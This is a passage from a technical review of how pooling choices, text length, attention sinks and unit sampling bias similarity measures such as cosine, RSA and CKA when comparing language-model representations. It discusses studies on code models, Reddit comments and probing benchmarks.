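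Small differences can still distort RSA, which usually depends only on the order of the distances. For four unrelated texts of 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens, the expected cosines put the six pairs of texts in the same order in two networks with nothing in common, one with $\rho=1$ and the other with $\rho=41$. In both, the two shortest texts are least alike and the two longest are most alike. Apart from small random fluctuations, RSA would give these networks a correlation of 1. Euclidean distance doesn't help, because the expected squared distance is $\sigma^2d\,(1/m+1/n)$, which produces the same order.

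However, the tokens of a real text are not independent draws. They share a topic and a style, which averaging does not remove. If each text adds its own vector $t$ to all of its tokens, the cosine between unrelated long texts levels off near $\|\mu\|^2/(\|\mu\|^2+\|t\|^2)$ instead of approaching 1.

In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for a rival explanation, that texts crowd together because they mix different content and that length matters much less. They lengthened sentences by repeating them, by adding the sentences that came next, or by adding random sentences from the same collection. For scientific abstracts, with ten sentences per text, adding random sentences reduced the average distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did.

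The two explanations are more compatible than they look, because the $n$ in the formula counts independent draws. Adding ten random sentences therefore raises $n$ a lot, while repeating one sentence leaves it unchanged. The formula predicts no crowding from repetition, so the mild crowding that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. One possible cause is attention between the copies, since the models process each lengthened text in a single pass.

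Gao and colleagues also calculate how far an average ends up from its own parts. If $k$ sentence vectors of length 1 have an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of $C$ from each other, their average cosine distance from the pooled vector is

$$1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{k-1}{k}\,C}.$$

For ten sentences, this is about 0.05 when $C=0.1$ and 0.26 when $C=0.5$. A pooled vector therefore represents a uniform text well and a varied text poorly. In the search test, the nearest neighbor of a sentence lengthened by repetition was almost always its own lengthened version. Adding other sentences instead lowered the match rate to about 70%, and the rate kept falling as texts grew.

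### Did length make Python look like a hub?

Some researchers have argued that code models process every programming language through something like Python. Mitra and Kumar tested whether length could make models appear to do this. They took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and averaged the hidden states of each solution. They defined a language's "Python proximity" as its cosine similarity with Python minus its average cosine similarity with the other languages. They then checked how well the length ratio (the smallest token count divided by the largest) predicted Python proximity across problems.

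The length ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in the code model CodeLlama-7B, 75% in a version specialized for Python, 67% in the larger CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Differences in the depth of the programs' syntax trees and in the tokens they shared added at most one percentage point. In Mistral-7B, a general language model, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in the cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

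Mitra and Kumar next replaced cosine similarity with linear CKA. In CodeLlama-7B, an increase of one standard deviation in the length ratio had been associated with an increase of 0.86 standard deviations in Python proximity. With CKA, it was associated with a decrease of 0.37, and the variance explained by all three predictors fell from 72% to 13%. For the translations in Mistral-7B, the explained variance fell to less than 1%. They conclude that the languages do have similar representations, but that Python's privileged position came from the metric.

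The cosines compare averaged texts, while CKA compares individual tokens, and only those that appear in both texts. It is therefore unclear from the result whether the averaging, the metric or the choice of tokens was responsible. Applying both metrics to the pooled vectors would have been a cleaner test.

The reversed sign is also fragile, since Mitra and Kumar obtained +0.51 with a third metric, the RV coefficient. On centered data, the RV coefficient and linear CKA have the same formula, so the opposite signs must come from the centering or from the tokens included in each calculation.

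The high CKA scores also don't show that the representations are similar. The average was 0.9997 for English and French in Mistral-7B, where some sentence pairs had as few as three tokens in common. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with three rows and 4,096 columns, have an expected CKA of about 0.9995, so a score of 0.9997 is little evidence of similarity without a baseline from unrelated sentences.

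A more basic problem is that the formula predicts an effect in the wrong direction. The expected cosine rises with the length of each program, so a language with unusually short programs should look less similar to the others. Suppose a Python solution has 60 tokens and the solutions in the other three languages have 100 each. With $\rho=41$, the expected cosine would be 0.65 between Python and each of the other languages, and 0.71 between any two of the others, making Python an outlier.

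Mitra and Kumar write that Python's compact code inflates its similarity to the other languages, but their coefficient of +0.86 means that proximity was highest where the lengths were most equal. The formula can explain this pattern, because the gap between 0.65 and 0.71 closes as the Python solution gets longer. But it can't explain why Python would be closer to the other languages than they are to each other, since Python's shorter length would lower its similarity to them.

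The formula depends on how long each text is, so the ratio of the lengths is the wrong quantity to track. In the simulation, one text had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333, so the formula gives a similarity of 0.71 for equal lengths and 0.79 for the most unequal pair. In the code data, unequal lengths went with lower similarity, which also fits the formula.

Studies disagree on whether Python looks like a hub. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 581 code snippets in seven languages, using averages that give later tokens more weight. They counted how often a snippet was closer to its own translation than to any other snippet. In both CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, C# aligned best with the other languages overall, and Python did comparatively badly.

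*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) examine whether language models process other languages through English. Mitra and Kumar extend their criticism to both studies, but these draw mainly on the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the hidden state at one position to see which token it would predict there. The logit lens doesn't average over tokens, so the length effect can't explain its results.

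Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, keeping both the averaging and the cosine. They compared solutions to the same competition problems in 11 languages, with average lengths ranging from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Before any correction, pairs of languages that differed more in length tended to have lower cosines, although the rank correlation never exceeded 0.49 in absolute value.

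Length mattered far more in comparisons of code with English problem descriptions. A programming language's similarity to English correlated with its average code length, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.88 for CodeLlama-7B and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In these decoder-only models, each token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The correlation stayed below 0.25 in StarEncoder, a small encoder in which each token's activations can depend on the whole text.

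Diera and colleagues then kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters and subtracted the average vector of all samples. After this, no language was close to all the others, but Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were still the closest to English in all three models. Shared vocabulary did not explain the ranking. So some of what sets Python apart remains after correcting for length, as a similarity to English. However, the length limits select unusually long Python programs and unusually short Rust ones.

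### The same comments, cut shorter

Long texts may also differ from short ones in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length by comparing unaltered texts. Liu and Shu (2026) avoided this problem in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words.

In DeBERTa-v3, an encoder not trained to compare sentences, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. It also rose in BGE, which was trained to compare sentences, from 0.452 to 0.612. In a third encoder, mpnet, it varied between 0.125 and 0.151 with no consistent trend. Training a model to compare sentences therefore doesn't always prevent the cosine from rising with text length.

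The DeBERTa numbers also show that the simple formula can overestimate the similarity between longer texts. If each word counts as a token, a cosine of 0.904 at 10 words implies a $\rho$ of about 1.06, which predicts a cosine of 0.993 at 150 words, but the observed cosine is 0.968. Such a gap is expected if every comment has content of its own that averaging preserves.

The study was designed to recheck an earlier finding by Liu about online discussion. Liu had applied the DeBERTa measure to two political forums and reported that after December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, conservative users' comments became more alike relative to their previous trend. The increase was 0.0081, an eighth of what truncation alone produces.

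Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that length. As the comments got shorter, their cosine similarity fell, which looked like growing diversity. The similarity stopped falling when the comments stopped shrinking, and the statistical model registered this as a break toward uniformity.

Liu and Shu used a length-only placebo to measure how much length contributed. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month, and repeated the whole analysis. The replacements preserve the distribution of lengths but remove any connection with the original topic, author or date. The test takes little compute because it reuses the existing pooled embeddings.

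The placebo series correlated at 0.97 with the real conservative series and reproduced 81% of the estimated difference between conservative and liberal users. But if short comments also differ from long ones in content, part of that 81% could be due to content rather than length. To rule this out, the researchers built artificial months from one pool of 8,000 comments, truncating the comments to match the lengths observed in each month. This reproduced 78% of the difference between the two groups with no change in content.

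By contrast, answers on the study's two largest technical sites from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, got longer after ChatGPT's release. Their DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations. The placebo jumped by 1.9 on one site and 2.1 on the other, so length can account for the entire increase.

### What subtracting the mean can and can't fix

Since the shared vector causes the effect, the obvious correction is mean-centering, which subtracts the collection's average vector from each text's vector. In the noise model, this makes the expected cosine between unrelated texts zero at every length.

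It works less well for related texts. If two texts have a content vector $t$ in common, their cosine after centering is approximately

$$\frac{\|t\|^2}{\sqrt{(\|t\|^2+\sigma^2d/m)(\|t\|^2+\sigma^2d/n)}}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $t$ in place of $\mu$, so a pair of long translations will still look more alike than a pair of short ones. Centering doesn't change Euclidean distances, so they still depend on length too.

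In real data, the similarity between unrelated texts still depends on their length even after the mean is subtracted. When Liu and Shu did this with DeBERTa, the average cosine was 0.337 for comments cut to 10 words, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150. The cosine is higher at both extremes because very short and very long comments each lie in their own region, away from the overall mean. The shared vector changes with length, so no single subtraction is right for all lengths. The vector may change partly because the first few tokens make up a larger share of a short text.

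Centering can also reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu reanalyzed 293 short stories from an experiment in which writers who received an idea from an AI model produced more similar stories than writers without help. With raw cosines, the AI-assisted stories were also more similar in all three encoders. After Liu and Shu subtracted the mean and rescaled every vector to length 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar than the others in all three.

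The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling them magnified small differences. For example, with the mean at the origin, the points $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$ are only 0.2 apart but have a cosine of −1, while $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 1 apart and have a cosine of 0.71. This can happen with any cosine computed after centering, because cosine ignores vector length.

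The same problem weakens one of the results from Diera and colleagues. A hub language, one at the center of all the others, would lie near the overall mean, so centering would shrink its average vector to almost zero. If three languages sit at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the middle one is the nearest neighbor of both others, but after centering its cosine with them is undefined. Centered cosines are therefore a poor way to look for a hub, and distances between the languages' average vectors would be better.

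In a second, more informative test in the same study, Diera and colleagues rotated the representations of two languages into the space of a third and checked whether solutions to the same problem still matched. Python ranked tenth of 11 as an intermediate between programming languages, but second between English and code. The test measures how useful a language's space is for matching, not where it lies, but the result still counts against Python as a general hub.

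Comparing texts of similar length is a more direct remedy. Liu and Shu sorted the comments into five bands by word count, averaged the raw cosine within each band, and then averaged the five results. With DeBERTa, the difference between conservative and liberal users fell from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. For RSA, the simplest equivalent is to choose inputs with the same number of tokens.

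### What an average leaves out

Mean pooling keeps only the center of a text's hidden states and discards how they spread around it, even when the texts being compared have the same length. Two texts can have nearly the same center even if the hidden states of one are tightly packed and those of the other are widely scattered, or if they spread in different directions.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure this loss with the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of moving one cloud onto another when the cost of each move is its squared distance. If both clouds are Gaussian, with means $\bar x_1,\bar x_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, the squared Wasserstein distance splits into two parts:

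$$W_2^2=\|\bar x_1-\bar x_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first part is the squared distance between the pooled vectors. When both clouds are aligned with the same axes, the second part, which pooling discards, is the sum over the axes of the squared difference between the two clouds' standard deviations.

Hara and colleagues rescale each text so that its average vector has length 1 and divide each part by 4. Calling the results $d_\mu$ and $d_\Sigma$, they define second-order collapse as

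$$\mathrm{SOCM}=(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma.$$

The score is high when two texts have similar averages but different spreads. It stays between 0 and 1 as long as the total variance of a text's tokens, after rescaling, is at most 2.

In the earlier four-text example, text $A$ has the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A text with the token $(0.5,0.5)$ twice has the same average. After rescaling, $A$ has a total variance of 1 and the other text has 0, so $d_\mu=0$, $d_\Sigma=0.25$ and the score is 0.25. Texts $A$ and $B$ have the same tokens in a different order, so averaging merges them too, but their score is 0. The score therefore does not detect any loss of word order.

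The researchers calculated the score for 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. They compared several encoders with contrastively fine-tuned versions. Contrastive fine-tuning moves the pooled vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart.

| Original encoder | Average score | After contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
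| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet 0.100 |
| nomic-bert | 0.139 | nomic-embed 0.122 |

GTE almost eliminated the collapse in both BERT and MiniLM. On Wikipedia, only all-MiniLM's score went up. On a second set of texts, passages from web searches, nomic-embed also scored slightly higher than its original. Across all 12 models, lower scores tended to go with better performance on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (a rank correlation of −0.68), though several of these models are versions of the same encoder.

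Hara and colleagues conclude that mean pooling works because fine-tuned encoders mostly avoid the collapse. In these models, the tokens of a text cluster tightly around their average, so averaging discards little spread. A plausible reason is that the contrastive loss depends on the tokens only through their average, so training pushes every token to reflect it. According to the paper, why training produces this clustering is still an open question.

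A low score can also result from a large shared vector, because of the rescaling. Adding $(5,5)$ to every token in the example above leaves the spread of $A$ unchanged, and averaging still erases the difference between the two texts. But the average vectors become much longer, so the rescaled variance shrinks and the score falls from 0.25 to 0.002. A strongly anisotropic model could therefore get a low score even though averaging loses just as much.

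The length effect occurs in decoder-only models, including CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral. The reassuring result about spread is less certain to hold for such models, because Hara and colleagues tested only encoders, none with more than 137 million parameters. Llama and similar models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't reward a good average. Their early tokens also can't use information from later ones, which should make it harder for all the tokens to cluster around one point.

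The untuned encoders may be the closest comparison, but their scores range from 0.117 to 0.396, which is too wide to predict a value for Llama. The score may also fail for Llama, because if one token has far larger activations than all the others, the rescaled variance of a text with $n$ tokens approaches $n-1$. For 100 tokens that is 99, far above the limit of 2. The two parts of the Wasserstein distance before rescaling would be a safer starting point. Adding a shared vector to every token changes neither part, although one token with huge activations could still dominate both.

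## How much depends on which tokens are read?

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, but in most current language models some tokens reflect far more of the text than others. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemma are all decoder-only models, in which causal masking stops each token from drawing on later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the weights of one head as

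$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right),\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i.\end{cases}$$

The model computes the tables $Q$ and $K$ from the hidden states, with one row of $d$ numbers per token. Row $i$ of $A$ contains the weights with which token $i$ draws on each token $j$. The softmax makes each row add up to 1 and turns $-\infty$ into a weight of zero. The first token therefore draws only on itself, the fiftieth on the first fifty, and only the last can draw on the whole text.

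In a causal language model, the first, last and average states contain different information. The first state depends only on the first token. Many models put the same start marker before every text, so the first state is identical for all texts and every distance between them is zero. The last state can reflect the entire text, but the model is trained to use it to predict what comes next, which may require only part of what came before. The average reflects content from throughout the text, and it mixes states computed from one token with states computed from all of them.

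Masking also affects how much a difference between two texts changes their average states. Suppose two 100-token texts differ only in token $t$. Masking makes all states before $t$ identical. If every state from $t$ onward shifts by the same vector, the average shifts by $(101-t)/100$ of that vector. Changing the first token therefore moves the average by the full vector, changing token 51 moves it by half, and changing the last token moves it by a hundredth, which makes the squared distance a ten-thousandth of what it is for the first token. The last state moves by the full vector in all three cases. Real shifts probably fade later in the text, so this example overstates the influence of early tokens. Still, two reviews that differ only in whether they end with "loved it" or "hated it" may have almost the same average.

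### One token can outweigh all the others

Some tokens also have far larger hidden states than the rest. Sun and colleagues distinguish two phenomena that often involve the same token. Massive activations are extreme values, sometimes in the thousands, in a few of a token's units. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of many heads' attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and the first token is always available to receive them.

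Massive activations exist only in the middle of the network. One or two early layers add extreme values to a token's state. Each layer adds its output to the existing state, so these values persist until layers near the end cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36.

Massive activations depend mainly on a token's position. In each of the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text. Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves the token's activation toward a direction that an early layer amplifies strongly. The same can happen to periods and newlines, because they attend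 mostly to themselves in some early-layer heads.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's state in Qwen3-4B keeps almost the same length and direction across inputs and throughout the middle layers. It can be hundreds or thousands of times as large as the other tokens' states. Including such a token in an average adds a nearly constant vector to every text's representation.

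Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and one of them is a sink with a state of length 1,000 in a fixed direction. It adds a vector of length 10 to the average. Let the other 99 tokens contribute a vector of length 3, at right angles to the sink's direction and unrelated between texts. The cosine between two such texts is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+3^2}\approx 0.92.$$

Without the sink, it would be 0.

The sink's share shrinks as texts get longer. If the other tokens' contribution keeps a norm of 3, the cosine is 0.999 between two texts of 10 tokens and 0.10 between two texts of 1,000. This is the opposite of the length effect described earlier, in which averaging makes long texts look more alike. The model and the layer determine which effect is stronger.

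A cosine of 0.92 between unrelated texts is misleading, but their order may still contain information. If the sink's length $S$ is much larger than everything else, the cosine between two texts is approximately

$$1-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2S^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the sums of each text's other hidden states. Ranking pairs by cosine is then almost the same as ranking them by the Euclidean distance between these sums. Sums grow with the number of tokens, so long texts tend to lie farther from everything else. RSA would therefore measure a different geometry from the one the analyst meant to compare.

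The sinks' constant contribution cancels out of Euclidean distance and CKA if all texts have the same length and the same number of sinks. If the lengths differ, it doesn't cancel. The same sink adds 10 to the average of a 100-token text but only 5 to that of a 200-token text, which adds 25 to their squared distance, more than the 18 that comes from their content. The sink also lowers the participation ratio, from 100 to about 5.8 if half the texts have 100 tokens, half have 200, and the other tokens' contributions vary equally in 100 directions.

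Training settings that barely affect a model's predictions can change the size of the distortion. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Turning off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 10.1 to 10.4. Adding a normalization step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but hardly affected how common attention sinks were. The distortion of the average therefore comes from the large activations rather than the attention they receive.

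No survey seems to have counted how often researchers leave these tokens out, and practice varies. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) excludes special tokens before pooling. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) mentions excluding only padding, as does the study of concept traces in Llama described at the start. Excluding special tokens doesn't always remove the massive activations. Qwen3-4B adds no start marker, so they occur in the first ordinary token of the text. Checking the length of every token's state vector at the chosen layer would catch these cases too.

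### Tokens the model reads and tokens it writes

A language model computes hidden states for both its prompt and the text it generates. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared the two in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images, without the images, to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They took final-layer hidden states from the first 128 tokens of each reply and used CKA to measure how well these agreed with the embeddings that DINOv2, a vision model, produced from the actual images.

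| Hidden states used | Agreement with image embeddings |
|---|---|
| Generated tokens, averaged | 0.410 |
| Generated tokens, maximum of each unit | 0.351 |
| Generated tokens, weighted by attention | 0.293 |
| Best single position in the reply | 0.291 |
| Prompt tokens, averaged | 0.184 |

Averaging helped with generated tokens but not with prompt tokens, where it did about as well as the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. This fits with causal masking, since early prompt tokens can't reflect the rest of the caption. The instruction to imagine the scene also came first and was always the same, so its tokens had the same states for every caption.

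The final token of the reply was a poor choice because replies were cut off at an arbitrary limit of 128 tokens. One reply, about a closed power station in Dublin, breaks off after the word "Now". In a separate test, Wang and colleagues looked up each caption's ten nearest neighbors and counted how many were also among the image's ten nearest neighbors. The overlap was 12.1% for the average over the reply's tokens, 6.2% for the last token of the caption, and 2.9% for the last token of the reply.

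Massive activations probably don't explain these results. The researchers left the prompt out of the averaged replies, used the final layer, where the extreme values have mostly disappeared, and clipped the largest remaining values. But the choice of layer makes the contrast between prompt and reply look larger than it might otherwise, because prompt tokens agreed best with the images at intermediate layers and the score of 0.184 comes from the final layer.

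Averaging might also raise the score just by smoothing out noise. To test this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each caption was matched with the wrong image. Averaging then no longer helped, and the score fell to the level expected for unrelated representations. They also added random noise to the averaged vectors, which lowered the score when the captions were matched with the correct images but not when they were shuffled.

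These tests require debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's inner product with itself and adjusts the centering accordingly, so that unrelated representations score about zero on average. With ordinary CKA, adding noise increased the score, even though the noise contained no information about the images.

The shuffled pairs show that averaging doesn't create agreement out of nothing, but they leave open why it helps. Suppose each pooled vector is a signal about the caption plus unrelated noise. Let $c$ be the score of the signal alone, and let $q$ be the squared size of the noise relative to the signal in the centered table of inner products. Debiased CKA is then approximately

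$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+q}}.$$

Averaging more tokens reduces $q$ and raises the score. With shuffled pairs, $c$ is zero, so the score stays at zero however much noise the averaging removes. A rise in the score caused only by noise reduction would therefore also pass this test.

Wang and colleagues argue instead that different parts of a reply contribute complementary information. Their best evidence comes from a second collection of images, which has captions for separate regions. Combining the model's replies about three regions of an image gave better agreement than any single reply. Combining three replies to the same prompt also helped, but this would be expected even if combining replies only reduced noise.

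A word does not always indicate what its hidden state contains. When the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply, agreement with the images rose sharply at those tokens, even though the phrase contains no information about the scene.

A score of 0.410 shows that the model arranges its replies somewhat as DINOv2 arranges the images, but not that averaged replies reveal more of the model's internal state in general. The prompt asked for visual content, and a reply can include facts that the caption leaves out. The reply's content clearly matters, since OLMo3-7B, another language model, agreed better with the images when it processed Qwen's replies than when it processed its own. Reply tokens are the wrong ones for studying how a model represents a caption while reading it, however well they match the images.

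### Comparing the choices on the same texts

Studies that use different pooling rules usually differ in their texts, layers and probes too. To isolate the effect of pooling, Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models. The concepts included toxicity, academic tone and hedging, and most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random passage with the concept than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance. These are six of the rules:

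| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical averaging over windows | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

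The first token scored at chance because it is the same start marker in every passage. The other five rules scored similarly. However, Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well plain averaging worked there, which may slightly favor averages.

The differences between rules are larger on some concepts than in the overall averages. Six concepts were so easy that nearly any rule worked. On six of medium difficulty, hierarchical averaging beat the last token in every model, by 0.042 to 0.113. But in Llama its average lead across all 17 concepts was only 0.003, so the last token must have done better, on average, on the other eleven.

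Agarwal describes scores on the five hardest concepts as near chance and concludes that no pooling rule would help much, but four of the five averaged between 0.39 and 0.41, clearly below chance. The passages without these concepts were rewritten versions of passages with them. If one version is in the training data and its near-copy is in the test data, a probe will tend to give the copy the wrong label. The low scores may therefore come from the test rather than from the models.

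The method for building a concept direction seemed to matter more than the pooling rule. Subtracting the mean vector of passages without a concept from the mean vector of passages with it gave an average AUROC of 0.737 across all pooling rules. RepE, which normalizes the difference within each pair of passages, averaged 0.591. This gap is about nine times the gap between hierarchical averaging and last-token pooling.

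However, that difference is between the best and worst of four construction methods. The best and worst pooling rules differ by even more, 0.278, or 0.174 if we ignore the first token. Among reasonable options, the construction method and the pooling rule both have small effects on the overall average. For example, using logistic regression instead of the difference of means lowered the score by only 0.006.

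Sadeghi and Becker's November 2026 comparison suggests that the best choice of tokens depends on the concept. They tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For truthfulness, the last token reached an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging across tokens lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016, a statistically significant loss in two of the three models. For sentiment, averaging raised the score by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A plausible reason is that a claim's truth can depend on its last word, whereas a review usually expresses sentiment throughout.

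Taking the maximum was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.101. Sadeghi and Becker applied a direction estimated from last tokens to every token and kept the highest score. Other studies instead take the maximum of each unit separately and then train a probe on the resulting vector. The poor result for the first method is therefore not evidence against the second.

In an October 2026 study of color, the choice of token mattered far more. Loyola and colleagues gave models short color descriptions such as "dull teal" and compared the resulting geometry with CIE-LAB, a color space in which distances approximate how different two colors look to people. The table shows the highest CKA in any layer for English descriptions. (Picking the best of many layers raises its own problems, discussed in the next section.)

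| Model | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.152 | 0.234 |

A researcher who used only the last token would conclude that Llama and Qwen organize colors much more like human vision than Gemma and Mistral do. Averaging across tokens instead makes the five models look about the same.

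Loyola and colleagues suggest that position and prompt format can have too much influence on the end of a sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's and Qwen's best last-token scores both come from layer 0, where each state is just the token's embedding, before any attention. The difference at that layer must depend on which token counts as last. Tokenizers may split color words differently, or the software may have selected the wrong position in padded texts.

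Researchers studying a single word can read just that word's tokens. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, did this to test whether language models group words into categories, such as birds or furniture, the same way people do. They put each word into a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then compared the mean activation over the word's tokens with the activation at its first token, the activation at its last token and the mean over the whole sentence, using eight models and eight sentence templates. The mean over the word's tokens agreed most consistently with human categories.

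This approach leaves out the first token of the sentence, where massive activations most often occur. But some of the consistency across templates is automatic, because in a decoder-only model the text after a word cannot affect that word's hidden states. Two of the eight templates that Shani and colleagues used differ only by a space at the end, so for the decoder-only models they count as one test of robustness.

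### Why probes can agree when distances don't

The color results measure geometry, while POOLBENCH and the comparison by Sadeghi and Becker measure how well a probe works. Probe performance can stay the same even if the distances change a lot, because a linear probe uses only one direction.

In a hypothetical example, two texts contain a concept and two don't. The first coordinate of each text's vector marks the concept and the second marks the topic. One pooling rule gives the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,4)$ for the texts with the concept and $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,4)$ for those without it. A second rule shrinks the topic coordinate to a quarter of its size.

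| Pair of texts | Squared distance, first rule | Squared distance, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept label, different topic | 16 | 1 |
| Different concept label, same topic | 4 | 4 |
| Both different | 20 | 5 |

A probe that checks the sign of the first coordinate is always right under both rules. But each text's nearest neighbor is the text with the same topic under the first rule and the same concept label under the second. The Spearman correlation between the two rules' representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) is only 0.5.

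More generally, if an invertible matrix $B$ turns every vector $x$ into $Bx$, a probe with weights $(B^{-1})^{\top}w$ gives every text the same score that a probe with weights $w$ gave before. The relative distances generally change, though, unless $B$ only rotates and rescales the vectors. When training data is limited, a probe may be easier to learn from some versions of the vectors than from others, but its accuracy doesn't measure how much the distances changed.

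The choice of pooling method can change even the order of a probe's scores while its accuracy stays the same. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to recognize sentences about environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts. For the environmental and social topics, accuracy under last-token, mean and maximum pooling differed by less than two percentage points within each of the four models.

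Hazenoot and colleagues then built paragraphs of ten sentences, varied how many were about the topic, and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. For mean pooling, the Spearman correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93. For the pooling rule with the best validation accuracy, which was the last token or the maximum in eleven of twelve cases, it was between 0.61 and 0.89. This makes sense, because an average changes with each additional sentence on the topic, while one strong sentence may be enough to set the maximum. Accuracy on single sentences did not reveal this difference. For the same reason, the gap of 0.016 between hierarchical averaging and the last token in POOLBENCH does not bound how much the choice of pooling rule changed the distances between passages.

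## What happens when only some units, texts or layers are sampled?

Choosing tokens gives one vector per text, but a comparison of two systems also depends on how many units each vector includes, how many texts the researcher uses and how many layers they try. Sampling too few units can give two systems with the same geometry a low CKA score, while sampling too few texts can give two unrelated systems a high one.

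### Too few units lower the score

Neuroscientists can record only a sample of neurons, and researchers sometimes keep only part of a network layer to save memory. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) works out how this sampling affects CKA.

Their result is easiest to follow if we write CKA in terms of pairs of units instead of pairs of inputs. Assume there are many inputs and every unit's activity has variance 1, and let $c_{\alpha\beta}$ be the covariance of units $\alpha$ and $\beta$ across the inputs. The numerator of CKA is the average of $c_{\alpha\beta}^2$ over all pairs with one unit from each system. The denominator is the geometric mean of two similar averages, one for each system, taken over pairs of units within that system.

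A unit's covariance with itself is 1. In a population of millions of neurons, pairs of a unit with itself are too rare to matter, and the within-system average is $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the population's participation ratio. But in a sample of $Q$ units, one pair in $Q$ is a unit with itself, which raises the average to

$$\frac1Q+\Big(1-\frac1Q\Big)\frac1\gamma=\frac1\gamma\Big(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q}\Big).$$

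The numerator has no such pairs if the two systems share no units, so it is right on average. The denominator is too large, which makes the score too low:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured CKA}]\approx\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\Big)}}.$$

Suppose two systems have identical geometry with a participation ratio of 300, and a researcher samples 200 units from each. The score's denominator is then about 2.5 times too large, so the score is about 0.40 instead of 1. A score of 0.95 would require about 5,700 units from each system.

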